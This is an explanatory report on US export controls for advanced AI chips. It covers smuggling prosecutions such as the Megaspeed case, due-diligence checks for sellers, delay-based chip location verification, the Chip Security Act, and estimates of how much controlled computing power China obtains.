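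The senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for records showing whether Nvidia contacted investigators in the Megaspeed case and whether Commerce halted its inquiry or handed it over. They asked for the records by December 1, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), but because they are in the minority, they can't force him to answer. Their joint statement does not accuse Nvidia or any Commerce official of wrongdoing. Senator Maria Cantwell has also challenged the department's handling of the case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports.

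Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, during this coverage. ChinaTechNews's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) attributed the pressure on him to reports about his personal relationships, and the joint statement four days later does not mention him. The timing alone does not show that he resigned over the Megaspeed investigation.

### Two smaller cases

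One of the first convictions came in a Texas case, in which Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, about 5,300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. The paperwork misdescribed the goods and hid their real recipients in China and Hong Kong. The clearest warning sign was that more than $50 million of the money came from China. A seller who compared the source of the payments with the claimed customers might have stopped the deal.

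The second case is still unproven. Prosecutors have charged Stanley Yi Zheng, a Chinese national, and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, with trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. If the charges are true, this group was far less ambitious than the one in the server case. Its shipments would probably have been too small to notice in trade statistics, so detecting them would have depended more on the seller's checks.

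### What a seller should check

BIS published a list of warning signs for AI chip sales in May 2025. Together with the cases above, it suggests the following checks:

| Check | What to ask for | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Shareholder registers up to the ultimate parent, and evidence of where executives work | A new company with no history, or a change of owner just before the order |
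| Site capacity | The electricity contract, cooling plans and an installation date | Too little power for the chips, or a warehouse instead of a data center |
| Payment | The name and country of the paying account | An unrelated company pays, particularly from China |
| Delivery | The full freight route, and serial numbers recorded at installation | A freight company as the final address, or a late change of destination |
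| Later inspection | A contractual right to visit at short notice and switch servers on | Long delays, or limits on what the visitor may touch |

Checking a site's power capacity takes little work, and the result is hard to fake. Running 4,000 B200s takes 7 to 9 megawatts, including power for the rest of the servers and the cooling. If the buyer has an electricity contract for two megawatts, it plans either to expand or to put most of the chips somewhere else. The seller can ask for the expansion contract and confirm it with the power company.

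Payment records are less conclusive, because a legitimate Malaysian operator may have a Chinese customer that pays in advance. Since November, though, the seller has needed to know about that customer anyway.

An inspector who only counts servers or only reads their labels can miss replicas. A working server can report the identity of each chip inside it, so the inspector should switch some on, but doesn't need to test them all. If 5 percent of the servers in a large data center were missing or fake, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The inspector has to choose the sample on the day of the inspection, because an operator who knows the choice in advance can prepare those 60 servers.

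### Checking a chip's location from signal delays

Inspections are too slow and expensive to cover every site, so some lawmakers want chips to prove where they are. Satellite navigation is a poor method because the signals barely reach the inside of a data center and are fairly easy to fake. The main alternative relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light:

1. A server at a known location, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
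2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the round trip took.

In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance. A radio link is faster, and the cautious figure is therefore 150 kilometers:

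| Round trip | Maximum distance by fiber | Maximum distance by any route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose a chip that should be in Johor replies to a landmark server in Singapore within two milliseconds. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip must be within 300 kilometers of Singapore. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers away, so a chip there would need more than 13 milliseconds to reply. Routing the chip's traffic elsewhere to disguise its location only adds delay and makes it look farther away.

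The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule China out. Delays arise because real networks rarely follow straight lines and the chip takes time to produce its signature. Each extra millisecond widens the possible area by 100 kilometers or more. Several landmarks in different directions can narrow the area again, but usually only to a region, not a building.

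A slow reply doesn't prove diversion, because a busy network or a badly configured firewall can cause one too. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be in China, but it may also be switched off, broken or on an isolated network. The method works best for deciding which sites to inspect. If 40 of an operator's 5,000 chips stop replying, they have probably failed, but if 3,000 stop in the same week, BIS should send an inspector.

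Location verification also can't show who is using a chip. A B200 in Johor reports the same location whether a Malaysian bank or a front for a company in Hangzhou is renting it. Location verification would therefore help with the kind of smuggling alleged in the server case but do almost nothing to enforce section 744.24.

### Objections to tracking chips

Customers worry that hackers might exploit any channel through which an outsider can contact a chip. A list of every advanced chip's location would also interest foreign intelligence services. Chinese officials have already used such fears against Nvidia. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged back doors in the H20, and Nvidia responded that its chips had none.

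Much of this concern is about remote shutdown, which location checks don't require. A chip can sign a random number without giving the landmark access to its data or the power to turn it off. A more serious weakness is that a smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could leave a small computer in Johor to answer in the chip's place. He would have to do this for each chip, which would be laborious for 10,000 of them unless he found a flaw common to all.

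A hundred landmarks, at an assumed $20,000 a year each, would cost $2 million a year, less than 0.1% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Chipmakers would spend more to build and test the feature, and might lose some sales to customers suspicious of it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

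Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, says Nvidia told him otherwise in private. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's reaction to the technical proposals was "yeah, of course we can do this," as quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster cosponsored the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Even if he remembers the conversation correctly, Nvidia may have meant only that it could build the feature for new chips, not that it could make it work for every customer by a legal deadline.

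Nvidia already has some of the technology. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) says that MIT Technology Review has since asked the company about its Fleet Intelligence software in connection with the bill. Optional software helps an honest operator show that its chips are in place, but a smuggler won't install it unless the seller makes it a condition of sale and follows up when a customer's chips never report.

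### The Chip Security Act and rewards for informants

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some kind of verification compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for diversion, but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

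That version does not necessarily require location signals, because Commerce could choose periodic audits at the customer's site or statements from the company instead. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, which gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. The server case supports this objection. Prosecutors say the defendants set up replicas before both inspections, so if Commerce met the law's requirement with scheduled audits, it could repeat a method that has already failed.

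The March version would cover chips already abroad only if someone moved or transferred them again, and a smuggler who did so would be very unlikely to add a tracking feature first. The act would therefore take several years to have its full effect, as operators replaced their older chips.

The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill on December 8. The text includes the act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill the next day, before final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track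 to pass the new controls within days. If the bill keeps the one-year limit and the president signs it in December, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay people who report violations 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. On a penalty the size of Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million. The bill is not among the three chip bills that Techkoll lists as part of the defense bill.

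Rewards suit this kind of crime because moving thousands of servers takes many people. Freight clerks, warehouse workers and bookkeepers in Malaysia or Thailand may see what is happening long before BIS does, and most of them earn very little from the diversion. They would also need protection from employers who retaliate, which American law can do little to provide abroad. A large reward would also bring in many false or useless tips, and Kessler told Congress that his investigators already had more leads than they could handle.

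## Estimating how much controlled computing power China still obtains

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies probably had access to AI chips with the computing power of about three million H100s. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad made up roughly half of that. These estimates are very uncertain because smugglers hide their shipments and cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers.

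### The estimates in one unit

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100 equivalents. They divide a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, which for most chips gives the same ratio as TPP. An H200 counts as 1, Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76 and the H20 as 0.15. The unit doesn't account for memory bandwidth, so it understates how useful an H20 is for running trained models.

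The table's smuggling estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The other 2025 estimates come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026). For 2026, the table uses Grunewald's estimate of how many licensed H200s had arrived by November, from *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), and Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for the year.

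| Source of computing power | Total by about the end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range | Known additions in 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally since 2020 | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | No reliable figure | Company sales data |
| Licensed H200s | None | None | About 40,000 | Estimate of arrivals |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | No reliable figure | Simulation from alleged cases and black-market sellers |
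| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | No reliable figure | Simulation from reported data centers |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 880,000 from Huawei | Company reports; for 2026, memory supply |

The middle figures for 2025 add up to 3.05 million. ChinaTalk used a lower number for smuggling and got 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk writer independently reached almost the same total by estimating how many chips Chinese developers would need to train and serve their models.

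The older legal stock consists almost entirely of models that BIS later restricted. The largest part is about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent in computing power to 224,000 H100s, followed by H800s equivalent to 116,000 H100s.

The table shows about two million H100 equivalents inside China, excluding rentals. The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million worldwide, so China's share would be around a tenth. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports the same share from customs records, and 72 percent for the United States. Chinese figures are somewhat lower. Trivium China (2026) reported in May that Inner Mongolia had 277 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second), about 17 percent of the national total. That implies roughly 1,630 exaflops for the country, or 1.65 million H100s if the figures count 16-bit operations. The Chinese figures may well leave out smuggled chips.

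### How researchers estimate smuggling

The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggled chips might have supplied 1 to 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a median estimate of 10 percent.

CNAS estimated black-market chip sales by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. Epoch AI later reused its ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller a year. Typical values of 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each give about 118,000 chips. Epoch assumes that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which brings the total to 144,000. But the sellers moved fewer than 8,000 chips if both inputs are at the bottom of their ranges, and 1.8 million if both are at the top. Simulating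 many random combinations of the inputs can estimate how likely each total is, but it can't make the inputs more certain.

Epoch also estimated smuggling from the supply side, starting with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which totaled about 282,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. It discounted that total because many of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China, then divided the result by the share of smuggling that comes to light.

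The assumed detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty. Suppose 150,000 H100 equivalents remain after the discounts. The real total is about 190,000 if investigators and journalists detect 80 percent of smuggling, and 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch's middle assumption is about 25 percent, which it bases partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

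The supply-side method gave a median of 530,000 and the seller-based method 700,000. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two methods use some of the same cases.

A single case can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. That case and Megaspeed make up almost 90 percent of Epoch's list. According to Grunewald, Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. If so, about two-fifths of the list would come off. Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that one broker helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, which is more than the roughly 157,000 on Epoch's whole list, though the two may overlap.

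Researchers also disagree about which chips the smugglers moved. For 2025, Epoch estimates 280,000 smuggled chips, 30 percent more than ChinaTalk's 216,000. The gap widens to 54 percent in H100 equivalents because Epoch assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

Trade records allow an estimate that doesn't depend on the detection rate. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to lie to Malaysian customs but less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China. At an assumed $350,000 per eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 73,000 chips. The comparison covers only one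 route, and trade records can disagree for reasons other than smuggling. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, has traced other chips to Chinese universities.

The highest recent figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) reported on December 4 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that would be a million H100s. If the chips were all B200s using two kilowatts each, they would be equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. Even the lower number is well above Epoch's median, but SemiAnalysis's figure probably includes chips smuggled during 2026.

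### Chips rented abroad

Rented computing power is even harder to estimate. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper figure is the total available for anyone to rent. King started with the 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, then subtracted sales to China, chips whose owners don't rent them out and capacity reserved for leading American developers. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it.

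ChinaTalk's figure of 1.03 million also starts from reported deals and includes an allowance for undiscovered ones. The biggest uncertainty is the size of a cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor with the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

Chinese developers seem able to use rented chips abroad for large-scale training, since Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained models this way in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in communicating with data centers abroad, but only the links inside a cluster have to be fast.

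BIS should be able to count part of this trade from the license applications that foreign operators must file under the November 2026 rule. Those applications do not cover rentals in the United States or rentals below the threshold.

### How Chinese are the Chinese-made chips?

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in 2026 are about four times as many, and each has far more computing power. Huawei's 2026 chips equal 880,000 H100s in total computing power, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Nvidia's equal.

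Some of that output depends on foreign parts. Investigators who took apart a 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch expects about 430,000 of the 2026 chips to be 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory, and another 80,000 to be newer Ascend 950DTs with smuggled memory. The 950DT has about half the H100's processing performance. Together, these chips would account for around 40 percent of Huawei's computing power for the year.

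In Epoch's model, the old memory stockpile runs out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Stopping memory smuggling may therefore limit China's own chip production over the next two years more than any rule about finished chips.

Huawei already can't meet demand for its AI chips in China. Shilov (2026) reported in September that the company had put off foreign sales for that reason, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

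### Horinger and Colossus 2

Single sites are easier to check, because satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could shed, and so how much power its computers could use. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened.

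Three working buildings at Horinger held an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together, these chips have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. On November 27, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, which lowers the figure to 5.5 percent.

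The Chinese site also gets less computing power for its electricity and money. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, or 2.1 kilowatts and $79,000 per H100 equivalent. A B200 needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, including cooling. Epoch projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

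The comparison shows how far behind China is in building very large clusters, but it exaggerates the national gap because Horinger holds only about 4 percent of the chips in China. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Reports of much larger sites should be read with caution. In July, James (2026) reported in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips. If the site were full and as efficient as Horinger, it would hold about 480,000 H100 equivalents. But Z.ai had switched on only part of it, and Cottier and Bye's broad search, published four months later, found nothing close to that size. Local governments in China have also built too many data centers, and The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* describes many as idle.

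### What DeepSeek reported about Ascend chips

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and said the system was already serving large numbers of users. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that, with prompts averaging 98,440 tokens, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token of an answer and then received about 138 tokens a second.

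DeepSeek reported that each chip handled 929,600 input tokens a second, but 97.2 percent of them repeated text the system had already processed, so it could reuse the stored results. Each chip processed only 26,030 new input tokens a second.

中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) compares Huawei's Ascend chip with an unnamed competitor. With few users, the Ascend produced an answer at 94 percent of the competitor's speed. Under heavier use, it processed prompts at 33 percent of the competitor's rate and generated text at 42 percent. DeepSeek would therefore need two to three times as many Ascends as competitor chips to serve the same users, which is feasible if Huawei can make enough of them.

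DeepSeek's figures are good evidence that Chinese chips can serve a leading Chinese model commercially. Training is harder, and the evidence that Chinese chips can handle it is weaker. SemiAnalysis reported earlier that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

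### Did the controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

The case that export controls slowed China rests mainly on scarcity. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if a good substitute were easy to buy. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". The think tank CFR calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. This is plausible, since that amount is more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. CFR also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, on which such an increase would take Huawei to almost four times Nvidia's 2026 level.

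Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls push China toward self-reliance. The best evidence is in software. In September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of six of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Shan and Patel expect the company to run mainly on Huawei's system by 2027 or 2028. A developer that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have much less reason to do that work. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive went further in August 2025, claiming that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. China's shortage of chips a year later contradicts that claim.

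Both arguments can be right, because the controls may have reduced China's total computing power while increasing Huawei's share of it. The real disagreement is over which effect will matter more in a few years. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030:

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
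|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese rentals through large American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict limits on rentals, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given rate of Chinese growth, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. Opponents of the controls would say that strict controls cause the faster growth. If they are right, the choice is between the top left and the bottom right of the table, and the American lead in 2030 is five times either way. Strict controls would still give the United States a larger lead in the meantime, at 12 times in 2027 instead of 7, but China would end the decade with a much stronger chip industry.

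To determine whether the controls sped up Chinese chip production, researchers would need to know how fast it would have grown without them. China's government wanted a domestic chip industry long before October 2022, so growth since then proves little by itself. A sharper rise in private investment and customer orders after each American restriction would support the view that the controls sped up production. A fall in output once the foreign memory runs out would be evidence against that view.

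The most useful test of whether Huawei's Ascend chips can compete with Nvidia's H200s would be to let Chinese companies choose freely between them at market prices. If they still bought Ascends, that would show Huawei's product is competitive, and if they switched back to Nvidia, that would show Huawei's sales depend on protection. Researchers can already run a rougher test using black-market prices. If the premium on smuggled chips disappears while enforcement stays strict, domestic chips have probably become good substitutes.

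### Why the gap between models is a poor measure

The gap between the best Chinese and American models is a weak measure of the controls' effect, though people often use it, because training a single model takes only a small part of a country's computing power. The 29,000 H100s in the earlier training example are 1 percent of what Chinese companies can use. A shortage is more likely to limit how many experiments these companies can run and how many users they can serve.

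A good Chinese model may also depend heavily on American chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to legal chip rentals abroad, and that a US agency was studying them. Anyone can run a model once its developers publish the weights, and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American infrastructure helps such models spread. Their popularity outside China is therefore weak evidence of how many chips China has.

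### Costs and Chinese countermeasures

China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. Nvidia sold none there the following quarter, and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs. Its total revenue from data center processors fell by only 1 percent, to $33.8 billion, because other customers bought more. Losing sales to China would reduce Nvidia's revenue more if it had chips it could not sell elsewhere.

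Chinese buyers paid about $12,000 for each H20, or about $80,000 per H100 equivalent. That is more than twice the $30,000 assumed earlier for an H100, although measuring in H100 equivalents undervalues the H20.

Beijing has since limited legal purchases itself, restricting H20 imports after Washington lifted its own H20 restrictions in July 2025. American licenses for the H200 allow up to 75,000 chips per customer, according to King, yet only about 40,000 have reached all of mainland China. The American conditions and the 25 percent tariff may explain some of the shortfall, but Beijing's reluctance probably explains more.

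China also has export controls that it can offer to ease in exchange for looser American ones. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to get China to restart shipments of essential materials. Since China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, each new American control has carried a risk to American factories that have nothing to do with AI.

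On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. A Chinese company that wanted to run such a model on rented chips in Malaysia might then need China's permission, and the data center's operator might need a US license.
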